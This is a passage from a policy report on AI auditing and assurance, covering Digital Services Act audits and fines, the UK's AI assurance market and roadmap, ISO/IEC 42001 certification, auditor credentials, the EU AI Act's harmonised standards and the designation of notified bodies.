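FTI's later experience with X shows how weak an auditor's position can be. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the coalition's advice and withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. In the second round, BDO reached no negative conclusion on any single duty, but it still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The independence rules would not have stopped X from seeking a lenient auditor, because they restrict how auditors are paid and how long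 they stay but let the client replace them. These events don't prove that X did so, and AliExpress moved in the opposite direction by hiring FTI.

### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

The sharpest conflict between an auditor and the Commission also involves X. FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that the company gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires, but the Commission preliminarily found that it did not. Even FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, had apparently relied too much on X's account of its own procedures. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, the first fine under the Act.

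Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that fines had reached €870 million a year later. AliExpress owed €550 million of this in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products, and Temu, another Chinese marketplace, owed €200 million. The published audits had given little warning. KPMG had declined to conclude on 19 of AliExpress's duties in the first round because of the Commission's investigation, and Temu had still not published an audit report by December 2025. We can't use these cases to estimate the audits' error rate, because the Commission investigates where it already suspects a breach, while auditors have to cover every duty.

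The Commission has been more willing than the auditors to judge particular features. For example, TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded users of its Lite app and made a binding commitment to the Commission. But enforcement is slow. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, which had led to 15 investigations, only three of which had ended. FTI published its criticism of X's risk management in 2024. When the Commission fined X a year later, it had not yet reached a decision on the same duties. A critical audit can therefore alert the public and the regulator to a problem early, if the auditor is willing to reach a conclusion.

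The third round of reports was still incomplete in early December 2026, so nobody can yet count its results. The reports published by then show companies using a benchmark that the regulator supplied. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, which advise that asking users to state their own age is not enough and that high-risk content calls for age verification. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now assess their child-protection measures against these guidelines. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, even though its auditor, FTI, found it non-compliant on protecting minors the year before. Pornhub argues that verification would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and again found the company non-compliant.

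On December 4, 2026, the Commission began a six-week consultation on how well the Act is working. The review could lead to similar benchmarks for other systemic risks, but Scott expects it to be largely a formality.

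## Britain's assurance market and the international standard for AI certifiers

New York and the EU required audits and left the market to supply the auditors, while Britain is trying to build the market first. It has no general requirement that AI developers hire an outside auditor, so the government relies largely on commercial demand for what it calls AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Assurance includes advice, training and testing software as well as auditing.

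In November 2024 the British government still intended to impose binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. By July 2025, however, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) described the proposed AI bill as being on "uncertain footing".

### Who the 524 firms are

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is in charge of the UK's AI assurance policy. Its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK. Together they employ about 12,570 people and produce £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it.

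| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The consultancy Frontier Economics made these estimates for DSIT. They cover businesses that supply assurance goods or services, and leave out universities, charities and research institutes because these don't provide commercial services. DSIT divides what the firms sell into technical tools for assessing AI systems, and consulting, training and procedural help for companies that want to set up their own checks. A firm can sell either without giving an opinion on whether a client has met a rule. DSIT gives no figure for firms that only audit.

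The total therefore overstates the supply of independent auditors. AI developers, the largest group of suppliers, know their own systems best, but their checks on those systems are first-party checks. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer. Excluding the developers and the in-house adopters leaves 266 firms.

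Most of those 266 are diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other things and seem to have very few people doing it. DSIT reports that specialised firms and AI developers account for 96 percent of the assurance workforce. That leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or two or three each. The 84 specialised companies are mostly small or very small, and some of them presumably advise clients or sell software and do no audits. *Going pro?* also defines a third party more strictly, excluding any auditor that has a contract with the company it examines, which rules out nearly all commercial auditors.

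The supply may be even smaller. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the total of 524 but also mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms, citing the same research, and doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the larger number includes foreign firms that sell in Britain.

The market seems to be growing. DSIT counted 84 specialised companies, compared with 17 in a 2023 government study, although the two studies may have used different search methods. If the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, DSIT expects it to reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The roadmap's forecast for the same year is £18.8 billion, assuming Britain removes the barriers to wider use of AI.

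### Why companies buy assurance without a mandate

DSIT found that most buyers want to protect their reputation. Demand is strongest in industries used to being checked, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Some demand comes from foreign laws. DSIT cites research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, which suggests that more British buyers now look to the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they seek assurance. The British market is therefore only a partial test of what happens without a mandate, because some customers are responding to mandates elsewhere.

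Many other customers are unfamiliar with some of the assurance services on sale. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT, 94 percent had heard of compliance audits, but only 62 percent had heard of bias audits and 35 percent of red-teaming. 44 percent felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists "positive externalities" among the reasons the market is smaller than it could be. A company pays the whole cost of an audit, but many of the benefits go to its customers and the public, so it tends to buy less auditing than they would want. Better information for buyers won't remove this problem.

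Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. They found that buyers were confused about what assurance firms offer, and that suppliers lacked skills, information and long-term funding. The market has these problems even though conditions should favour it, since mistakes in defence and security can kill people and the government itself is the customer. The intelligence agencies built their own assurance teams when the outside market was new, and still do most of the work themselves. Police forces can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they return to the same few vetted companies. One official wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, outside firms to assess systems against them, and the government then to validate the results. A large public buyer could create measurable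 criteria in this way without a general audit law.

### The roadmap's four barriers

In the roadmap of September 2025, the government identified four barriers to a trustworthy market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

Buyers can't easily tell a good assurance provider from a bad one. Certificates of competence exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, issued any of them. The technical standards that would show what a good assessment involves were still in development. The government also cites World Privacy Forum research to suggest that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT's earlier account of the same research is more cautious, because the figure includes tools that only mention or recommend a problematic metric.

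Firms struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. In a study for the government, the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, found that all AI auditors need to know about risks, regulation and the sector they work in. Those who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

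Access to information is a problem for both auditors and their clients. Depending on the job, an auditor may need training data, a model's parameters, its outputs, records of changes or management documents. Clients worry about revealing commercial secrets, and a client that doesn't know what the auditor needs may share too much and weaken its own security. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tested a technical remedy, a secure enclave in which outsiders can evaluate a model without exposing confidential material.

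The last barrier is innovation, because assessment methods may not keep up with AI. Developers know the most about new models, outside firms see little of how developers build them, and investors have little incentive to fund new testing methods.

### Why Britain chose to start with people

The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. It left certification of AI products out of the roadmap.

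Certifying a process means checking a method, such as a bias audit or a performance test. BSI, the national standards body, already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and uses an international document, ISO/IEC 24027, to standardise how it measures bias. If such methods were certified, buyers could know that two firms measure bias the same way. But firms often combine several methods for each client, and certification is slow. Certification under the Common Criteria, a scheme for the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average, and many companies opted out because of the cost. The government also feared that certifying methods now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make methods harder to update.

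To accredit a firm, UKAS needs a standard to check the firm's work against, and the government found too few suitable standards. The services firms sell also vary so much that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them.

That left professionalisation, which the government judged to have the most potential in the near term. It suggested starting with AI auditing because auditing is more mature than other assurance work. The roadmap's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets out the competence expected in different cybersecurity jobs. However, the government thought it was too early to create a regulated professional body, and asked for a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first.

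The order makes sense, since people can learn to weigh evidence before every technical standard is ready. But the lack of standards limits this option as well as the other two. An examiner can test whether a candidate understands sampling or the law, but can't test whether they apply the accepted threshold for a dangerous capability if nobody has agreed on one. The roadmap does even less for access and independence. It includes plans to map the information auditors need and then write guidelines, but it gives auditors no right to see that information. The code of ethics is voluntary, so auditors can sell audits without signing it.

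### Progress since the roadmap

The government launched the promised consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. The founding members listed in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that co-published *Going pro?*. The consortium has an initial term of one year to produce the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds a registration process to the plans.

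None of this was finished by late September. *One year on*, in which the technology trade association techUK announced a meeting about the roadmap, described all three documents as under way. The sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards.

The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The government has since created a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the laboratory responsible for the country's measurement standards. The centre will research how to evaluate AI systems, especially highly capable ones, and help companies develop and validate assurance products. NPL received the contract by direct award. It is worth £10.5 million before tax and is estimated to run from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the procurement notice on Find a Tender (2026), the government's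 contracts website.

ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes from that sum, little remains for anyone else. In September, techUK still planned to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so the first round was probably delayed.

Measurement is a sensible thing to spend the money on, because tested methods are among the things auditors most lack, and no single audit firm has much reason to develop them for its competitors. But the work will take time to affect audits, and the consortium's first term ends before the centre is much more than a year old.

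### ISO/IEC 42001 and the standard for its auditors

British firms can already obtain an internationally recognised certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in late 2023. It sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. A certificate covers the organisation and gives no assurance about any particular model.

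When a developer applies for a certificate, the certifier checks that it has a procedure for assessing the risks of its AI systems, someone responsible for that procedure, and records of staff following it. The certifier doesn't have to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer's risk assessment concludes that it can't, the certifier mainly examines how the developer reached and recorded that conclusion.

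BSI (2025) announced ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 as the first international standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for certifiers on competence, impartiality and audit time. Competence matters because an auditor who knows only information security might confirm that a risk assessment exists without noticing that it ignores how the model behaves with real users. Impartiality matters because a certifier that helped to design a client's management system would be auditing its own work. Rules on audit time make it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering cheap audits that are too short to find problems.

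BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and pointed out that AI developers supply much of Britain's assurance. It has a commercial interest, since it certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and gains if buyers distrust its unaccredited competitors. The concern is still reasonable, given how many developers are in DSIT's count. ISO/IEC 42006 can only partly address it, because it gives accreditation bodies a standard to check certifiers against but doesn't stop other firms from selling AI audits under their own rules.

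Accreditation was at an early stage when ISO/IEC 42006 came out. In September 2025 UKAS was still running a pilot to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. By then BSI had certified KPMG Australia and others, and Anthropic had announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Anthropic's certifier did its work about half a year before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so nobody could have assessed the certifier against that standard at the time.

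### What a certificate proves about a safety law

A regulator can take an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a developer has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them by a set procedure and keeps records. Auditors need those records to check whether the company kept its safety promises. An auditor working under a safety law could start from the certifier's findings about record-keeping and spend more time on the safety tests.

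But the certificate doesn't show that the company complies with the law, because the certifier checked the company against different requirements. The developer in the earlier example promised to test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons. Suppose it forgot to test one model, discovered this a month later, recorded the failure and changed its procedure. A certifier could reasonably treat the correction as a sign that the management system works, and let the company keep its certificate. Under a law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the same record is evidence of a breach, and the auditor has to decide whether the breach was material.

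The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. A certificate for a commercial chatbot service may not cover an experimental model that only the company's researchers use, so anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope first. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management that the EU's AI Act requires.

### Credentials for individual auditors

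Several organisations already offer people a way to show that they can audit AI, or at least know something about it, but their requirements differ considerably.

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, offers a credential for experienced auditors called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Candidates must hold a recognised audit qualification before they take the exam, so they should know how to gather evidence, but they may never have tested a language model. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP), which requires an exam but no background in auditing. Its holders may understand AI law and governance without having audited anything. BABL AI, Brown's firm, runs its own certification for algorithm auditors, so it both provides training and competes in the audit market.

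The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) is trying to organise the profession more broadly. Brown reported in May 2026 that it was developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training courses. Until those are in place, buyers can't treat IAAA membership as proof that an auditor has met a common standard of skill.

The Alan Turing Institute's research for the government found that the AIGP and courses in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit could each supply some of the skills an AI auditor needs. None of them gave newcomers a clear route into the job.

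For *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. Interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify them. *Going pro?* recommends certification in separate tracks, so that someone could qualify to assess AI in finance without needing expertise in social media. Separate tracks would also suit the Turing Institute's distinction between people who audit governance and people who test systems. An audit of a frontier developer would need both, so a regulator would have to consider the whole team's qualifications as well as those of the person who signs the audit.

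Some interviewees warned that certification might not make auditors' practices consistent enough to improve their work. The concern is plausible because auditors conducting New York's bias audits disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison in a simple ratio. An exam on bias and employment law would have settled the question only if the examiners had already agreed on the answer.

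## The EU AI Act's technical standards

The EU's AI Act relies on Europe's standards bodies to decide in advance what auditors and regulators should check. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024. Its most detailed requirements apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. Some high-risk systems are AI components of products that already need safety checks, such as machinery. The others are used in eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (for example, software that ranks job applicants), essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

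Many of the AI Act's duties are too broad to audit as they stand. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without specifying how many errors a hiring tool may make. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but those now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, including frontier models, the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give developers the same legal protection as harmonised standards would.

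### From a legal duty to a standard

The process begins when the Commission sends a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements it wants standards for. The request for the AI Act covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging (automatic records of what a system does), human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission sent it to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 European countries. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

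JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. Their experts join through national standards bodies and come from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but don't write the text. A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone in a member country can comment and the national bodies vote on it. The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

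A published standard has no special status under the Act until the European Commission has reviewed it. The Commission said in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry in February 2026 that it reviews standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It requires reproducible tests and requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Auditors need audit criteria with much the same qualities. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

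If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's guidance on the standards. A provider can choose not to use the standard, but then has to show in some other way that it complies. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption applies only to the requirements covered, so following a standard on quality management creates no presumption about accuracy.

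A vague standard can do more harm than no standard. Once the Commission has cited the standard, a provider that has done the minimum can rely on it, and the authority has to prove that the minimum wasn't enough. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023 and asked for the standards by April 30, 2025. The Act was still under negotiation, so JTC 21 began writing standards for a law whose text could change. When the Act entered into force, the committee had only nine months left before the deadline.

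In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. JTC 21 missed its deadline, but the drafts would probably have failed the Commission's final review even if they had been on time. During 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one based on the final Act.

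In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. One measure allows a standard to skip the formal vote if the national bodies supported it at public enquiry.

A month later the Commission proposed to delay the law as well. The proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would have started the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available. The EU's legislators chose fixed dates instead. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, late standards and slow preparations in the member states made compliance more burdensome than expected.

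The regulation has been in force since July 27, 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for systems in the eight listed areas now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, they start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. Because the dates are fixed, the duties will apply even if some standards are still missing.

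### Where each standard stands

The first finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it has carried a presumption of conformity since October 14.

The other main standards were still drafts in July 2026, when Luxembourg's standards body listed them in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The table compares their progress with JTC 21's plans from late 2025. The plans come from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with JTC 21's inclusiveness group. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

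| Subject | Standard | Plan in December 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Enquiry closes January 22 | Adopted in July, cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft finished by mid-December | Sent to enquiry with a draft dated May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry starts January 23 | Draft in circulation by July |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Enquiry starts January 23, in one standard with logging | Separate drafts in July |
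| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry starts February 11 | No general draft among the main projects in July |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Working draft by early 2026 | In development in July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft by early 2026 | In development in July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | New draft before Christmas | Draft in circulation by July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry starts by February | In development in July |

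JTC 21 has also reorganised the work. The May draft on risk management refers to a single standard on "logging, transparency and human oversight", which JTC 21 had split into three by July. On accuracy, the July list includes methods for evaluating particular kinds of system, such as computer vision, but no general accuracy standard.

CEN and CENELEC are unlikely to meet their target of the last quarter of 2026 for the whole set of standards. EN 18286 took exactly a year to gain legal effect after its working group agreed on a text. At that pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect around May 2027, about seven months before the first duties begin. It may take longer, because the working group on EN 18286 had agreed unanimously, while the risk management draft was more contested. Even at the same pace, a standard whose text was not settled by early December 2026 would gain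 legal effect after the duties begin.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

### What an auditor can check

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their systems, managing data and reporting serious incidents. Providers must also set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over the whole life of a system.

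Auditors can check much of this. At a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, an auditor can ask for the testing procedure, find out who approves new versions, and compare the dates of test reports with release dates. But meeting a quality management standard doesn't show that the tests were any good. Since October 2026, providers have been able to gain a presumption of conformity for their procedures, but Europe still has no harmonised standard for the accuracy of the systems those procedures produce.

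CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) deals more directly with the AI system itself. The provider must identify what could go wrong when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. It must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks that exceed its criteria for acceptable risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable overall. It must also keep watching for problems after the system goes on sale. The provider needs competent staff, a test plan and a risk management file that documents the work. An auditor can use the file to check each of these steps.

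But the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk. The draft requires these criteria to be objective, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose one company requires its hiring tool to select women at no less than 90 percent of the rate for men, and a competitor settles for 70 percent. If both write down their reasons, test their tools and meet their own criterion, an auditor could pass both. The draft also requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, so an auditor could object that 70 percent falls short. The auditor would then have to establish what the state of the art is, and another might disagree.

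The wording closely follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also lets manufacturers decide what level of risk is acceptable. This approach is easier to apply to medical devices, because their makers mostly deal with injuries and deaths and can weigh them against the benefits of treatment. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It is much harder to rate the severity of an unfair job rejection, or to decide how many of them a faster hiring process would justify. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only "informative", so providers don't have to follow it.

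There are good reasons not to put a numerical limit on discrimination in the standard. The same standard has to work for exam grading, border control and credit scoring, and a committee of technical experts has no democratic mandate to choose the limit. But until a court or regulator sets one, auditors will be in much the same position as those who audit online platforms under the Digital Services Act, who often have to measure a company against its own benchmarks.

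The planned standard on bias may not solve this. According to ETUC, the biases it covers include those "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which again depends on what the companies want. The Commission will have to decide whether standards like these satisfy its own rule against arbitrary choices. If it applies the rule strictly, it may have to send the risk management standard back. If it doesn't, auditors will be able to use the standard to check a provider's reasoning about risk but will have little basis for rejecting the provider's conclusion.

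### Why the work is slow

JTC 21 works by consensus, so a working group has to address sustained objections before a draft can move on. In late 2025, the group on risk management had more than 400 "reconsideration requests" to work through. By November it had finished those about definitions and the general requirements, but was still working on those about the risk management process. A month later it was also reviewing the draft's scope to clarify which organisations it applied to.

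The Commission put most of the blame on a shortage of technical expertise when it spoke to JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. About 200 people had registered for the meeting, but the committee needed more people who understand machine learning, can write requirements that someone else can test, and have an employer willing to pay for years of meetings. Audit firms and AI developers are competing for largely the same skills. The group working on datasets was still asking for more contributions in December.

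Public money helps a little. StandICT, an EU-funded programme, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts on digital standards. That averages less than €8,000 each, which covers some travel and a few weeks of work but is not enough to match a salary at an AI company.

Fundamental rights make the standards harder to write. European standards bodies have long experience with product safety, where engineers can often test whether a machine guard works, but much less with turning rights into technical requirements. The draft on risk management also has to address differences in how rights are protected. Consumer and equality organisations take part in JTC 21 to press for stronger protection, and the consumer body ANEC has written a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. JTC 21 is still preparing separate guidance on assessing a system's impact on these rights.

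JTC 21 had to write a new quality management standard for the Act, EN 18286, because the Commission rejected the obvious existing candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, which certifiers already use for AI management systems. Adopting an international standard would have been quicker, and the Commission prefers to do so when one fits the law, but ISO/IEC 42001 has a different objective and concept of risk. It helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a biased hiring tool could be a small risk to the company that sells it but a serious one to the applicants it rejects.

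Some of the delay came from checking drafts early. In late 2025 the Commission reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and found it needed improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. This slowed JTC 21 down, but finding the same faults after publication would probably have been worse. The Commission says standards in other fields often failed after publication when it relied on outside consultants to assess them.

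### Objections to the faster procedure

The October 2025 measures included skipping the formal vote. The technical boards also asked JTC 21 to have a small drafting group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments".

ETUC reported the following month that some experts in the working groups had concerns about these decisions. The measures give a few people control of the text while the hardest compromises remain, and everyone else sees the result late. Under the boards' decision to skip the formal vote, JTC 21 would address comments from the public enquiry in the next version of the standard. A national body could support a draft overall but warn that one clause was too vague to audit, and CEN and CENELEC could still publish that clause unchanged. If the Commission cited that version, providers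 could rely on it until a better one replaced it.

CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They pointed out that the working groups would still see every draft and that the public enquiry would stay open to all. JTC 21's chair also took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures. The calendar that JTC 21 presented in November kept strictly time-limited periods for resolving comments, so at least some comments could still change the text.

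The open enquiry addresses the concern that a small group could write the standards unseen. It does less about the concern over haste, since comments achieve less when there is little time to act on them. The case for speed was strong in October 2025, when the high-risk duties were due to start in ten months, but it has weakened now that the EU has postponed them. JTC 21 could use some of the extra time to resolve comments before publication.

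Critics had already questioned who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), based on interviews with more than ten people involved, argues that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google push for light requirements, and that civil society is outnumbered and underfunded. The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts in a survey. It added that an organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and that the work needs industry's technical knowledge.

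Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because JTC 21 doesn't publish its experts' employers. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. A survey of members also can't show who does most of the drafting, or whether an "independent" consultant has clients in the industry. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients and JTC 21 to publish its minutes. The Commission has resisted applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a fair objection to the ban, but it doesn't justify letting companies anonymously help write the rules for their own audits.

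The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. On November 27, 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

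## Who certifies compliance under the EU AI Act

Most companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will check their own compliance. Before putting such a system on the market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 of the Act determines whether the provider or a notified body carries out the assessment. A notified body is a certification body that a member state has designated to assess products under an EU law.

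### Who needs an outside certifier

In seven of the Act's eight listed high-risk areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, the provider follows a procedure called internal control. The provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation, without needing outside approval. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore certify its own compliance in the EU, while New York City requires an independent audit of similar software.

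The eighth area is biometrics, which covers identifying people at a distance, sorting them by biometric traits and recognising their emotions. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by four experts at Germany's national accreditation body, sets out the rules. A provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the European Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Most of the standards are unfinished, so if the duties began today, all providers of new biometric systems would need certification by a notified body. Delays to the standards therefore increase demand for notified bodies and leave them with less to check systems against.

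Biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, are an exception. Under Article 43, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a market surveillance authority (a public regulator that checks products on the market) acts as the notified body for these systems. The assessment of some of the most intrusive uses of AI will therefore depend on whether these regulators have qualified staff.

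For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the product's own law sets the assessment procedure. The AI counts as high-risk only if that law requires a third party to assess the product. Jacobs and colleagues object that legislators drew up these product categories without considering the risks AI might add. A product that was exempt from third-party assessment because it was simple can become more dangerous with an AI component and remain exempt. Most custom-made medical devices also need no assessment by a notified body, even in risk classes that normally require it.

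Jacobs and colleagues also found that many product laws allow assessment procedures that don't include an audit of the manufacturer's quality management. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, requires assessors to cover quality management as well. It took effect ten days after their article came out.

The Omnibus should also reduce the number of products that need AI certification. Under the European Parliament and Council's new wording, AI used only for convenience, performance or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. AI requirements for machinery will be set through machinery's own regulation. But that regulation already requires outside assessment of machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, so some of the demand for certification will shift to other certifiers.

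Nobody yet knows how many systems will need a notified body. It will probably be a small share of high-risk systems, but the work will recur, because a substantial modification requires a new assessment and companies change software more often than physical products such as lifts.

### How a company becomes a notified body

A testing company that wants to certify AI systems, such as emotion-recognition software, applies to its country's notifying authority, the public body that assesses and monitors certifiers. The application states which procedures and types of AI the company claims to be competent in. Since July 2026, applicants have had to use a list of codes to describe these, with separate entries for emotion recognition, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. If designated, the company becomes a notified body and can work only on the types of AI that its designation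 covers.

The company would normally seek accreditation first. For the AI Act's own procedure, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends checking certifiers against EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for bodies that certify products, because the certifier has to examine technical documentation as well as management systems. The recommendation isn't binding. A company can also apply without accreditation if it supplies other evidence of its competence.

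The notifying authority then checks the company against Article 31. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It needs liability insurance and permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI. Those staff may not be directly involved in designing, marketing or using high-risk systems, which excludes many of the people who understand those systems best unless they change jobs.

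If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it isn't. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides. Otherwise the company can start work, and the Commission gives it an identification number and lists it in NANDO, its public database of notified bodies.

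The notifying authority continues to monitor the notified body and can suspend or withdraw its designation. It must then review the certificates the body has issued and have any unjustified ones withdrawn. If a member state fails to act against an incompetent notified body, the Commission can. Public authorities have less control over the auditor in New York's bias audits and in audits under the Digital Services Act. The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, but a lenient body risks losing its designation.

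### Which countries can designate certifiers

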